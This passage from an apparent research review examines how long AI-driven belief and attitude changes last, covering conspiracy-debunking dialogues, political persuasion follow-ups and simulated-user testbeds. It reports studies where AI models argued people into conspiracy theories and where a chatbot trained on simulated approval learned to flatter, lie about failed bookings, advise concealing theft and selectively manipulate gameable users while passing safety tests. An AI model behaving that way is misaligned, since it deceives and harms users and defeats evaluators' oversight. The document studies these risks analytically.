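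Independent experiments protect against a data error better than any reanalysis, because they collect new data. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College. Nyhan doesn't mention recontacting participants in his comments there, so these replications may support only the immediate effect.

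### Later dialogues and their follow-ups

Later studies have found the same immediate effect with other beliefs and other models, but they add little about how long it lasts. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested dialogues in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024, and again after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The experiments included 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, who held conspiratorial views of the event. In each experiment, a debunking dialogue with one of Google's Gemini models lowered belief by about 7 points compared with an unrelated chat.

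The follow-ups asked about different events. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, police charged another man with trying to assassinate him, and the researchers asked 270 returning participants about that incident. Those who had been through the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever know the truth.

The follow-up to the Kirk experiment was larger and less encouraging. About a month after the dialogues, 872 participants answered questions about a recent shooting at a Mormon church in Michigan, and the dialogues had no detectable effect on their answers. The dialogues did lower belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points, close to the 2.5-point fall in general conspiracy belief after two months in the 2024 study. But the 3.3-point drop was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for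 which participants returned.

These follow-ups test whether scepticism about one conspiracy theory transfers to others. They didn't repeat the questions about the original event, so they don't show how much of the original change remained. Costello, Rabb and colleagues also estimate that 12% of a person's immediate change in belief about the Kirk killing was still visible in their beliefs about the church shooting, and 19% in their beliefs about other popular conspiracies. These figures come from comparing people who changed more with people who changed less, whichever group they were in, so they don't measure retention. The researchers treat them as only suggestive.

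Two other studies concern beliefs with strong ties to identity or party. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, a report from ADL, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, describes an experiment with 1,224 adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Participants were randomly assigned to a debunking dialogue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, or to one of two control conditions. The dialogue substantially reduced belief, and participants who had viewed Jews unfavourably came to view them more favourably. ADL's summary describes the reduction as durable but doesn't state how much of it remained or how long the follow-up lasted.

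In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues found that conversations tailored to a person's own beliefs reduced inaccurate beliefs behind election denial. The 2024 experiments had already shown an immediate effect of 10.6 points on belief in claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election.

### Facts or the messenger

People might change their minds in these dialogues because of the arguments, or because they regard an AI system as an impartial expert. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The first experiment used GPT-4 and the second used GPT-5.2. The table shows the average fall in belief, on the 100-point scale, from just before the conversation to just after it.

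| Experiment | Version of the conversation | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| First | Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| First | AI instructed to inform, without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| First | AI replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| First | Participants know in advance that the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| First | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| First | AI instructed to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 3.8 |
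| Second | Standard dialogue | 14.6 |
| Second | One tailored message instead of a dialogue | 11.8 |
| Second | Conversation about something unrelated | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only removing the facts and reasoning made a clear difference. The other features may still contribute something, because the comparisons could reliably detect only large differences (roughly 6 points or more). In the second experiment, the single message had an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect, which suggests that back-and-forth conversation adds fairly little.

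The instruction for the version without facts also ruled out citations and logical argument, so the model used analogies, stories and appeals to empathy instead. These did little to reduce belief. In the doorstep conversations about immigration, by contrast, personal stories changed people's views, while arguments alone did not. However, the canvassers were trying to change how people felt about a group, whereas a conspiracy theory is mostly a claim about what happened. A real person's account of their own life is also rather different from an analogy written by a chatbot.

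The source of the arguments seems to matter less. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 955 people in which belief fell by a similar amount whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or to a human expert. *Just the Facts* pools three experiments and reports that the effect was about 2 points larger for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in AI, but it was still 10.7 points among people with low trust.

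In the 2024 study, about 1% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret programme of mind-control experiments. The dialogue did not reduce their belief in it, and this result differed significantly from that for the other theories. The estimate is very imprecise with so few people, but it is what we'd expect if evidence was what reduced belief in the other theories.

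The facts also have to address the person's own reasons for the belief. After the attempt on Trump's life, some participants read a list of 15 checked facts about the event instead of talking to the AI. The list lowered belief by only about 1 point more than an unrelated chat, while the dialogue lowered it by 7. Hardly anything was known about the gunman's motives at the time, so the model relied less on evidence than in dialogues about older conspiracy theories, and more often urged caution, asked questions and recommended credible sources. This also lowered belief, though by less than the 12 to 17 points in the 2024 experiments, so specific facts can't be the whole explanation.

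Both experiments in *Just the Facts* measured belief right after the conversation and not again, so they can't show whether a change based on facts lasts longer than one based on something else.

### Do corrected facts last longer than changed attitudes?

Giving people facts to remember does not guarantee that a change of belief will last. Ordinary fact-checks supply facts, but their effect fades about as fast at first as that of opinion pieces. The political dialogues in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* were most persuasive when the model included many facts, yet no more than 42% of the effect remained after a month.

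Follow-up length explains part of the contrast with political attitudes. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14% of the effect remained after five to ten months, while the conspiracy study stopped at two months. If the political effect had faded at a constant rate, between 46% and 67% of it would have remained after two months. The upper figure is about the same as the 68% of the conspiracy effect that remains on the pessimistic assumption about dropouts. But the two results nearly match only if the political effect faded at a constant rate, and persuasion usually fades fastest at the beginning. The political dialogues with a one-month follow-up had already lost more than half their effect by then.

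Differences between the samples may matter more. Participants in the conspiracy experiments chose the belief themselves, wrote out their reasons and usually held it with some confidence. In most experiments on political persuasion and fact-checking, the researchers choose the question, and many participants have no settled opinion about it. In Hill and colleagues' terms, they probably answer from memory, so the effect fades as they forget the message. A committed believer has a stored opinion, and a dialogue that answers their reasons one by one could change that opinion for longer.

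A believer's surroundings could also help preserve the change. Someone who stops believing that the moon landings were faked will seldom hear the idea defended in the news, while someone who changes their mind about taxation will soon hear the other side again. Friends who share the theory could help reverse the change. In *Just the Facts*, even people who said that most of those close to them agreed with the theory moved by about 7 points, but the experiment doesn't show whether those friends later talked them back into it.

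It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond paid survey participants. In *Debunkbot Analysis*, Dollman (2025) examined data from a public website where anyone could try the debunking chatbot. Of the visitors who finished, 61% became less certain of their theory and 17% more certain. These visitors were unusually well educated and mostly Democrats. The website had no control group or follow-up.

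In one sample, people who heard evidence against a belief they had chosen and explained kept most of the change in belief for two months. This doesn't show that changes in factual beliefs generally last. To find out whether the change lasted because the subject was factual, researchers would need to recruit people with equally firm factual and political beliefs, have the same model argue against both, and question everyone again on the same dates.

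### Arguing people into a conspiracy theory

Tests for manipulation usually concern the opposite case, in which an AI system gives someone a false belief. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI model argued for a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about, and their belief in it rose. Right after participants gave their final ratings, the researchers told them that the model had deceived them. A second AI conversation then corrected all the false claims, which reversed the increase in belief.

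Correcting the participants was responsible, but it made it impossible to measure how long the false belief would have lasted otherwise. None of the dialogue studies described here left an induced conspiracy belief in place and measured it again weeks later. The two-month result from the 2024 study is a poor substitute because its participants were already believers, while the participants here were undecided and may change back more easily. The claims also differed in accuracy. A professional fact-checker judged 127 of 128 claims from the 2024 debunking dialogues to be true, so a participant who looked them up would usually have found support. Someone who looks up a false claim may find a rebuttal, which would shorten the effect, or a community of believers, which could prolong it.

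The corrections worked, which shows that people readily abandon a new false belief within minutes if they learn that the AI deceived them. Users misled by a chatbot in ordinary use would seldom receive such a correction and might keep believing the claim for much longer.

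## Political attitudes and donations after a dialogue with AI

When an AI system persuades people of a political opinion rather than a conspiracy theory, researchers can usually leave the opinion in place and ask about it again later. Their follow-ups suggest that most of the effect of one conversation disappears within about a month, though a small part was still measurable after as long as ten months.

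### The first two weeks

Sheen (2025), in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, studied attitudes to a legal market in kidneys, a policy few people have thought much about. In the first of two experiments, 632 Americans rated the idea on a nine-point scale. Most then had a short exchange with GPT-3.5, which argued in favour, while a control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view. The chatbot's effect was 0.42 standard deviations immediately afterwards and 0.26 a week later, or 62% of the initial effect.

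The second experiment used GPT-4o, a newer model, and added free trade as a topic. The effect was 0.36 standard deviations at first. After a week it was 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Sheen still describes these arguments as persuasive in the long term, because people who talked to the chatbot were more favourable a week later than at the start. But the control group had apparently drifted in the same direction, so the chatbot did not cause all of that change.

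Sheen also tested participants' memory of the conversation. Those who said they remembered it vividly had changed slightly more (a correlation of 0.12), but those who remembered the arguments accurately had not. This fits the idea that people remember a conclusion but forget the reasons for it, though the correlation is very weak.

A chat can also have a lingering effect on how people feel about political opponents. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Democrats talked for five minutes with a bot about how Republicans think about environmental policy. A week later they were still about 0.15 standard deviations warmer towards Republicans than the control group, and the difference was largest among the most extreme partisans.

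One dialogue, aimed at a general disposition rather than a view on policy, had an effect that didn't fade in two weeks. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, tried to increase intellectual humility, the recognition that one's beliefs may be wrong and open to revision. A language model explained the idea, asked participants to apply it to some scenarios, and then had them come up with their own scenarios. A control group had an unrelated conversation of the same length. The effect on a seven-point questionnaire scale was 0.187 points both immediately after the dialogue and 14 days later.

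That result is imprecise. Of the 400 participants, 346 answered the follow-up, and the confidence interval for the change between the two measurements runs from a loss of about 0.09 points to a gain of the same size. The effect at follow-up could therefore have been anywhere from about 50% to 150% of its initial size. The dialogue also taught people what an intellectually humble person is like, and they then answered a questionnaire about whether they were like that. Some may have learned only which answers sound good, which they could easily remember for two weeks.

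### One month

The best estimate for political opinions at one month comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which British adults discussed policy with a model for about nine minutes. The follow-up of GPT-4o's effect included only people who had answered both times. The 36% and 42% mentioned earlier come from separate sets of conversations, the first covering ten issues and the second several hundred. Since the two figures are close, the result probably doesn't depend on a few unusual issues.

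*Deep canvassing using AI* found a similar figure, 30–40%, after five weeks, although its follow-up took place during the 2024 American election campaign.

Changes in opinions of candidates may fade slightly faster. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had Americans talk to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, with about 1,500 and 2,100 people according to Scientific American, produced shifts of about 10 points. But Lin and colleagues report a follow-up only for the American election, so it is unknown how long the larger effects lasted.

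More than a month after the American conversations, the difference between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump groups was 26% of its original size and no longer statistically significant. Lin and colleagues had planned a different analysis, which used each person's immediate change to predict their change at the follow-up. It gave 34%, or 25% assuming that the 16% of participants who didn't return had all gone back to their original preference.

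The planned analysis is more sensitive, but it can overstate retention. Suppose Ana rates her preference at 40 before the conversation and 50 after it, only because her answers vary a little from moment to moment. Her two ratings together are a better guide to her settled view than the first alone, so the second would help predict her rating a month later even if the conversation had no effect. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational, but they think confounding is very unlikely because the first two ratings were only about eight minutes apart.

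Their results for voting intentions depend heavily on the method of analysis. The planned type of analysis gives retention of 50% for intending to vote for Harris and 63% for intending to vote for Trump. In a direct comparison of the groups, nearly all of the effect on intending to vote for Harris remained, going from 3.06 percentage points to 2.97, while the effect on intending to vote for Trump fell from 2.22 points to 0.04. There is no obvious reason for one effect to last and the other to vanish, so the most likely explanation is that both follow-up estimates are very noisy.

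### Two to four months

Velez and colleagues measured the same effect six more times over nine weeks, in a pilot for their covert persuasion experiment. For nine days, their chatbot either argued that social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account whenever the subject came up. They paid participants to discuss it, so the pilot was closer to an ordinary persuasion experiment than to the covert test that followed.

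While the instructions were active, the one-sided chatbot had an effect of 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 after three weeks, between 0.06 and 0.08 from the fifth week to the eighth, and 0.03 after nine weeks, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero. Slightly different sets of people answered each survey, so these figures show only roughly how much of the effect lasted.

The chatbot's effect lasted longest on whether people thought scientists agree that social media is harmful. More than half of that effect remained after eight weeks, compared with about a third of the effect on the index of all five questions. The difference is well within the margin of error, so it is at most weak evidence that people hold on to claims about what experts think for longer than general opinions.

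Sheen followed the participants in the first kidney experiment for even longer, with 449 of them answering after seven weeks and 350 after eighteen. The chatbot had used one of four kinds of argument: utilitarian (about the overall benefits), deontological (about moral duties), emotional or narrative. According to Sheen, only the narrative arguments were still effective at seven weeks. Only the people who had heard one were significantly more favourable than at the start (p = 0.045).

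This is weak evidence that the effects of stories last longer. The change was 0.22 standard deviations in the narrative group, which was barely statistically significant, and 0.19 in the utilitarian group, which narrowly missed significance. A test for differences between the conditions found none. By eighteen weeks, the change in the narrative group also narrowly missed significance.

With the four kinds of argument combined, people were still 0.32 points more favourable to kidney markets eighteen weeks after talking to the chatbot than before, while the control group had hardly changed. But the difference between the two groups was 0.14 standard deviations at seven weeks and 0.13 at eighteen, and neither was statistically significant. The effect may therefore have lasted four months or disappeared.

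### Five to ten months

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up. In September 2026 they invited everyone from their British experiments to a new survey, and 2,782 people rated their opinions again, usually about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The later figure has a confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3 points, so retention was probably between 3% and 26%.

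The human persuaders, who included professional canvassers and champion debaters, had an initial effect of 7.3 points. It later fell to 0.4 points, which is 5% of the initial effect and not distinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining advantage over them was 1.5 points.

The AI retained at least as large a share of its effect as the human debaters did, although there was reason to expect its effect to fade faster. Its replies averaged nearly 300 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. Readers have less opportunity to think of objections to long, rapid messages, and attitudes formed without much thought tend not to last. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that an effect lasting months is hard to explain as participants saying what the researchers wanted to hear.

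The researchers did not preregister the follow-up. Many participants also had several conversations, and some discussed the same issue in more than one of the studies. A later conversation could have renewed the effect of an earlier one, so the 14% may be too high for a single conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether persuasion changes how much people donate. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional canvasser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

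About four and a half months later, the same people received another £1 and chose again. Neither effect was detectable. The AI group gave an estimated 1.4 pence more than the canvassers' group, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 5.0 pence. This doesn't show that effects on giving fade faster than effects on opinion, because 14% of the AI's original lead of 14.7 pence would be about 2 pence, which is inside the interval.

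A donation also differs from an opinion because the charity keeps the money even if the donor later loses interest, so an AI system rewarded for donations doesn't have to keep the donor persuaded.

### Longer waits, longer half-lives

A single constant rate of fading can't explain all these results. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that roughly 40% of the effect remained after one month, which at a constant rate means a half-life of about 23 days. After ten months, only about 0.01% (0.4^10) would remain. An effect of 12.9 points would have shrunk to about a thousandth of a point, but Hackenburg and colleagues found 1.9 points.

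A half-life calculated from the later result doesn't predict the earlier one either. A fall from 12.9 to 1.9 points in ten months means a half-life of about 3.6 months. At that rate, 83% of the effect would remain after one month, about twice what researchers found.

The table shows the half-life each follow-up implies, assuming its effect faded at a constant rate. For Sheen and Velez and colleagues, the share left is the later effect divided by the first, although not everyone answered both times. The study of intellectual humility is missing because its effect didn't shrink and so has no half-life.

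| Study | Subject | Delay | Share left | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheen, second experiment | Kidney markets and free trade | 1 week | 36% | 5 days |
| Sheen, first experiment | Kidney markets | 1 week | 62% | 10 days |
| Velez and colleagues, pilot | Social media | 3 weeks | 58% | 27 days |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | British policy | 1 month | 36–42% | 20–24 days |
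| *Deep canvassing using AI* | Immigration | 5 weeks | 30–40% | 20–26 days |
| Lin and colleagues | American candidates | Over 1 month | 26–34% | At least 15–19 days |
| Sheen, first experiment | Kidney markets | 7 weeks | 33% | 31 days |
| Velez and colleagues, pilot | Social media | 9 weeks | 16% | 24 days |
| Sheen, first experiment | Kidney markets | 18 weeks | 31% | 74 days |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British policy | About 10 months | 14% | 110 days |

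The half-life mostly gets longer as the delay increases, from days to more than three months, as we'd expect if effects fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards. A half-life from one of these studies is therefore a poor guide to delays much shorter or longer than that study's.

### A durable residue, or different studies?

The formula with a durable residue can reproduce both British results. If 14% of the effect never fades and the rest has a half-life of about 17 days, then 40% is left after one month and 14% after ten months. The formula also fits the social-media pilot reasonably well, although the pilot was not used to choose those numbers. It predicts that 51% of the effect should be left after three weeks (58% was observed), 35% after five (36% observed), 23% after eight (35% observed) and 21% after nine (16% observed). Each observed figure has a standard error of about 25 percentage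 points.

The part that lasts need not be permanent. If three quarters of the effect had a half-life of two weeks and one quarter had a half-life of a year, about 40% would also remain after one month and 14% after ten. The two descriptions differ only later. After two years, a permanent part would still be 14% of the original effect and the slowly fading quarter would have shrunk to about 6%, but no study of AI persuasion has followed participants for that long.

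The alternative is that the British studies measured different things. The one-month figure comes from conversations with GPT-4o, which used one of eight strategies at random, including storytelling. The ten-month figure comes from conversations with six models, some of them much newer, which were all told to persuade by providing information. Those conversations typically lasted 14 minutes instead of nine and covered only ten policies, which the debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well. Perhaps the effects last longer when the conversations are longer, the models are better, and the issues are ones on which people are easier to persuade.

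If the effects decay at a constant rate, explaining the whole discrepancy would require the effects of the later conversations to have a half-life nearly five times as long. A few extra minutes and a better model seem unlikely to make that much difference. The donations are also evidence against a constant half-life of 110 days, if the effect on donations fades as the effect on opinions does. At that rate, about 6 pence of the AI's original lead over the canvassers should have remained after four and a half months, which is slightly above the top of the confidence interval. The formula with a durable residue predicts about 2 pence.

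The best way to separate the two explanations is to question the same people several times. In Sheen's first experiment, the implied half-life rose from 10 days to 74, although the model and the issue stayed the same. This is only suggestive, because the true later effects may have been zero. The newspaper opinion pieces provide stronger evidence that fading slows down, but their readers never talked to an AI system. A lasting or slowly fading part is therefore the more likely explanation, although differences between the studies could still account for some of the gap. To settle the question, researchers would need to survey one large group a week, a month and a year after a single conversation.

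### Repeated conversations

Many people talk to a chatbot every day, so the combined effect of many conversations may matter more than the effect of one. The earlier calculation for repeated doses applies here. With one equally effective conversation a month and 40% of the effect surviving each month, the total levels off at 1.7 times the effect of a single conversation. If 14% of each conversation's effect does not fade, the total is already 2.9 times the effect of a single conversation just after the twelfth.

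The effects of real conversations may not accumulate like this. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect of the covert persuasion grew over time. Participants differed in how much they tended to talk about subjects that gave the chatbot an opening to bring up universal basic income. The third who did so most had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third who did so least, but the chatbot's effect on them was no larger.

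Rapid fading may be part of the reason. The effect was 0.10 standard deviations among people who had talked with the chatbot about money or work in the 24 hours before the final survey, 0.06 among those who had done so in the week before it, and 0.03 in the whole sample. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, and people who had recently talked about these topics may differ from the rest in other ways.

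The experiment also tested repeated hints more than repeated arguments. In a typical conversation that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the single openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues had planned to question everyone again four weeks after the experiment ended, which would have shown how long the effects of both approaches lasted, but they dropped this follow-up because the covert effect was so small.

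*Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* tests repetition more directly, though with persuasive messages about climate change rather than conversations with AI. The experiment gave 2,588 people either one message or three, spaced two days or a week apart, and measured their opinions for up to ten weeks. The extra messages made the effect more durable, but only in the short term.

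Sheen suggests that repeated sessions might make attitude change more lasting. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage over human persuaders was much smaller months after the conversation, so they conclude that the real-world consequences of AI persuasion may depend on how often people talk to these systems. They leave open whether repeated conversations would only sustain the effect or make it grow.

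## Simulated users who start afresh in every episode

The effects of repeated conversations can't accumulate in most simulated users, because a prompted language model normally begins each conversation with nothing carried over from the last one.

### How a prompted model plays a user

When the simulated user is again Alice, who worries about her health, a language model reads the prompt that describes her and writes her first message. The program passes this message to the assistant, adds the assistant's reply to the text that Alice's model reads (its context), and has the model write her next message. At the end, a model reads the conversation and rates the assistant as Alice would. The program then clears the conversation, which also erases any change in Alice's beliefs, and loads the next prompt.

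*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) builds its simulated users in much the same way. Each user receives a persona and a scenario as standing instructions, and the dialogue so far as chat history. Chat models need a message to answer, so the program gives each user a neutral opening cue that the assistant never sees. The study crosses 14 kinds of user with six kinds of assistant and 100 scenarios, giving 8,400 set-ups for each combination of models.

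If the assistant's second reply convinces Alice that a weekly burger is harmless, that reply is still in the conversation, unaltered, forty messages later. Its influence may weaken as the conversation gets longer, and the original description of Alice as worried may make her answers more worried again, but the passage of time alone doesn't make the change fade.

Forty messages could also represent one evening or two months. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions a mental health problem ten times. This may be curiosity if it happens in a single conversation but may point to a serious risk if it happens over ten weekly sessions, even though the amount of text is about the same. The time span also matters for persuasion, since much of a chatbot's effect on real people fades within weeks.

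Some simulators track the user's state separately. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), one version has a model update a record of the user's internal state after each exchange. This makes a change of mind easier to inspect, but the record is also text and lasts only if the program saves it. *EmoAgent* (2025) gives simulated patients psychological tests before and after a conversation, which measures only the immediate change.

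### Training a chatbot on simulated approval

Williams and colleagues used simulated users to study what a chatbot learns when its developer trains it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. The same model usually also played the users and rated the replies.

In the experiment's four environments, users talked to a therapy chatbot about a problem such as gambling, tried to book a ticket, asked whether to do something risky for the first time, or asked a political question. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 starting situations, enough that training never used the same one twice, so every conversation was with a new user.

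In each round of training, the chatbot talked to a batch of users, and the rating model scored every reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training made the chatbot more likely to give replies like those in the first group and less likely to give replies like those in the second. The revised chatbot then talked to a new batch of users. Unlike the chatbot, the users carried nothing over from earlier rounds.

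Before training, the chatbot behaved well almost everywhere. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of taking medication from work and selling it to buy tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and advised her on how to hide it. When the booking tool failed, the chatbot told users their booking had gone through. Training on simulated feedback also made models from Google's Gemma 2 family more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters.

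In those runs, every user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then made as few as 2% of the therapy users gameable, meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. The rest wanted sound advice. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gameable users and still advised the others properly.

The chatbot told the simulated users apart by character traits listed in notes about each one. According to its instructions, it had compiled these notes in earlier conversations with the user. In fact, there had been no earlier conversations, and Claude had written the notes as part of the starting situation. The chatbot seemed to remember its users, but nothing it did could add to the notes.

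The chatbot learned to use even irrelevant traits, such as colour preference when gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. In another version, the two groups had identical starting situations, so the chatbot could only tell them apart by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When 2% of the users were gameable, the trained chatbot scored the same as the untrained one. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm.

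### What the reward depended on

Very little of this behaviour required a lasting change in what the user believed.

| Environment | Turns | What the chatbot learned | What earned the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | To encourage harmful wishes | Agreement with a wish in the user's prompt |
| Political questions | 1 | To agree with even extreme views | Agreement with an ideology in the user's prompt |
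| Booking | 2 | To lie about failed bookings or discourage users from booking | What the user believed when rating the reply |
| Advice on risky actions | 2 | To leave out the risks | The user's decision and how the user felt afterwards |

In the first two environments, the user sent one message and rated one reply, so the user's beliefs didn't have to change. The rating model's instructions specified what the user wanted. For example, a gameable overspender "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The chatbot only had to recognize such wishes and go along with them.

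In the booking environment, a false belief only had to last until the user gave a rating. Williams and colleagues point out that users would probably discover such a lie eventually. When they used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying and instead learned to discourage users from booking, for instance by casting doubt on the trip. This tactic comes closer to changing what the user wants, but its effect still had to last only briefly.

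Only the advice environment rewarded the chatbot for a decision that affected what happened next. After the chatbot's reply, a model estimated how likely the user was to do something harmful, such as gambling or neglecting their medication. The program used this estimate to decide at random whether the user had done it, then told the user the result and how it had felt. The researchers made the harmful choice feel good, which could raise the later ratings. They describe this set-up as unrealistic.

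In all four environments, a change of mind that lasted ten minutes would have earned as much reward as one that lasted ten years. Williams and colleagues accordingly call the behaviour "feedback gaming" rather than the established term "feedback tampering", which they think suits deeper and more lasting manipulation, such as changing someone's values.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on approval can teach a chatbot to flatter and deceive, even when only a few users reward it for doing so. That result doesn't depend on how quickly people forget, but it requires some real users to rate replies as the simulated ones did. The experiment can't show whether a chatbot would learn to change people so that they are easier to please in a later conversation, because the simulated users never came back for one, even in an exploratory trial with longer conversations.

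When the researchers had one trained chatbot write out its reasons before replying, it justified encouraging a man's drug use partly by the need to keep him coming back to therapy. But no simulated user could come back, and return visits earned no reward. Testers who relied on such statements might infer a long-term strategy that the training had never rewarded.

### Users who never regret anything

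Williams and colleagues name short-sightedness as one source of bad feedback, since people may approve of a reply before its harm appears. If a real pharmacist took the chatbot's advice and lost her job, she might give its next reply a thumbs-down or delete the app. The simulated pharmacist is gone as soon as she has rated the reply, so training never includes the feedback she would have given once she regretted taking the advice.

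A real person might trust the chatbot less after following its bad advice, but the simulated gameable users start afresh in every episode, so they are as easy to win over in the last round of training as in the first.

Resetting simulated users after each episode removes gains from manipulation as well as losses, because the chatbot has to win over every user again. Leaving out users' regret makes manipulation look more rewarding than it is, but leaving out their lasting compliance has the opposite effect. Which error is larger depends on how long regret and compliance last in real people.

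Even if simulated users had a memory, their regret would count against earlier advice only if the training method added up rewards across conversations. Otherwise, a thumbs-down from the pharmacist in March applies to the reply she is reading then, not to the advice the chatbot gave in January. Mitchell and colleagues criticize current reinforcement learning for language models because it accounts for only immediate preferences.

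*RLHS* (2025) instead has users rate a chatbot's advice after they see its consequences. When a user acts on a recommendation, for example by buying a product, a model simulates the outcome, such as whether the product meets the user's requirements. The user can therefore regret a purchase within a single episode, but this doesn't determine what the user will believe in the next one.

### How far answers can move within one conversation

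A belief change that exists only in the context is temporary, but it can be large. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked AI models about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, then asked again after two models from different families had argued opposite sides for ten rounds. GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 54.7% of cases, and its agreement moved an average of 29.2 points towards the other side on a scale from 0 to 100. Claude 4 Sonnet's stated beliefs shifted in 24.9% of cases. When the other model set out to persuade GPT-5 by supplying information, GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted in 72.7% of cases.

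These are before-and-after comparisons, so chance may explain some of the switching, but probably not much. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers to a set of political questions after researching political figures and their writings online. The moral dilemmas may have been more evenly balanced, however, which would make chance switches more likely.

Geng and colleagues define a shift in belief as a change between two probabilities:

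p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c)

The probability that the model gives answer y to question x can shift when the accumulated text c precedes the question, but the model itself does not change. If the program deletes c, the probability returns to what it was with no earlier conversation. Retention is then zero, however large the shift was.

The researchers measured the shift with the conversation still in the context and leave open how long such shifts last, so the 54.7% is not evidence of lasting change. An assistant that saved notes between conversations could keep some of the shift, but how much would depend on what the notes contained. The models also answered as themselves, without a persona, so the experiment doesn't show how far they would move when playing a particular person.

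Models also differ greatly in how quickly they change their answers under persuasion, so the choice of model partly decides how persuadable a simulated user is. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, used false arguments to challenge six models' answers to yes-or-no questions. On general knowledge, four persuasive messages overturned a correct answer in 16% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and about 96% for the much smaller Llama 3.2-3B. In the smaller model, 82.5% of all changes came immediately after the first message. A test that used this model as its simulated user would find that nearly any manipulation worked at once.

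After each message, Huang and colleagues checked the model's belief with a separate question, and kept the question and answer out of the conversation. Otherwise, the model would have read its own answer before the next attempt to persuade it, and the measurement could have changed the belief.

### Bringing the same user back

Many testbeds still use a single conversation. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (October 2026) runs one conversation of at most six turns for each scenario and model. Mitchell and colleagues report that most current simulators cover only a few sessions, and that longer simulations tend to become unrealistic.

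The simplest way to bring a simulated user back for a later session is to save text. In *Momento* (2026), the simulated user can look up earlier dialogue in a stored memory. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) provides a summary of the facts from earlier sessions of the same project. *AnnaAgent* (2025), which simulates people seeking counselling, divides its memory of past sessions into three levels by time. In all three, a change of mind lasts only if the program stores it and supplies it again. A summary might record that Alice ordered a burger but leave out that she has stopped worrying about her health.

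A simulated user may carry nothing over from one session to the next, even when a test runs several sessions. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tests whether an assistant asks questions whose answers will help it in later sessions, but its simulated user has only a persona and a current task, with no long-term preferences. In *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), each persona has up to 1,991 sessions over a simulated quarter of a year, and its preferences change, as when a user gradually loses interest in a favourite director. But the simulator generates these changes to test whether an assistant's memory keeps up with them, so they don't show what changes an assistant could cause.

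*Mind2Dialogue* (2026) comes closer to storing a belief. Its simulated user fills in a report on their own state, and the program supplies that report again in the next session. Under the prompt's rules, beliefs and values change "slowly and only with genuine justification", while emotions respond to the current message. A changed belief would stay in the report until something justified another change, much as in a permanent-shift user. The rule for beliefs could also cause a test to miss manipulation, because a user who changes their mind only for good reasons should resist the bad ones a manipulative system might use.

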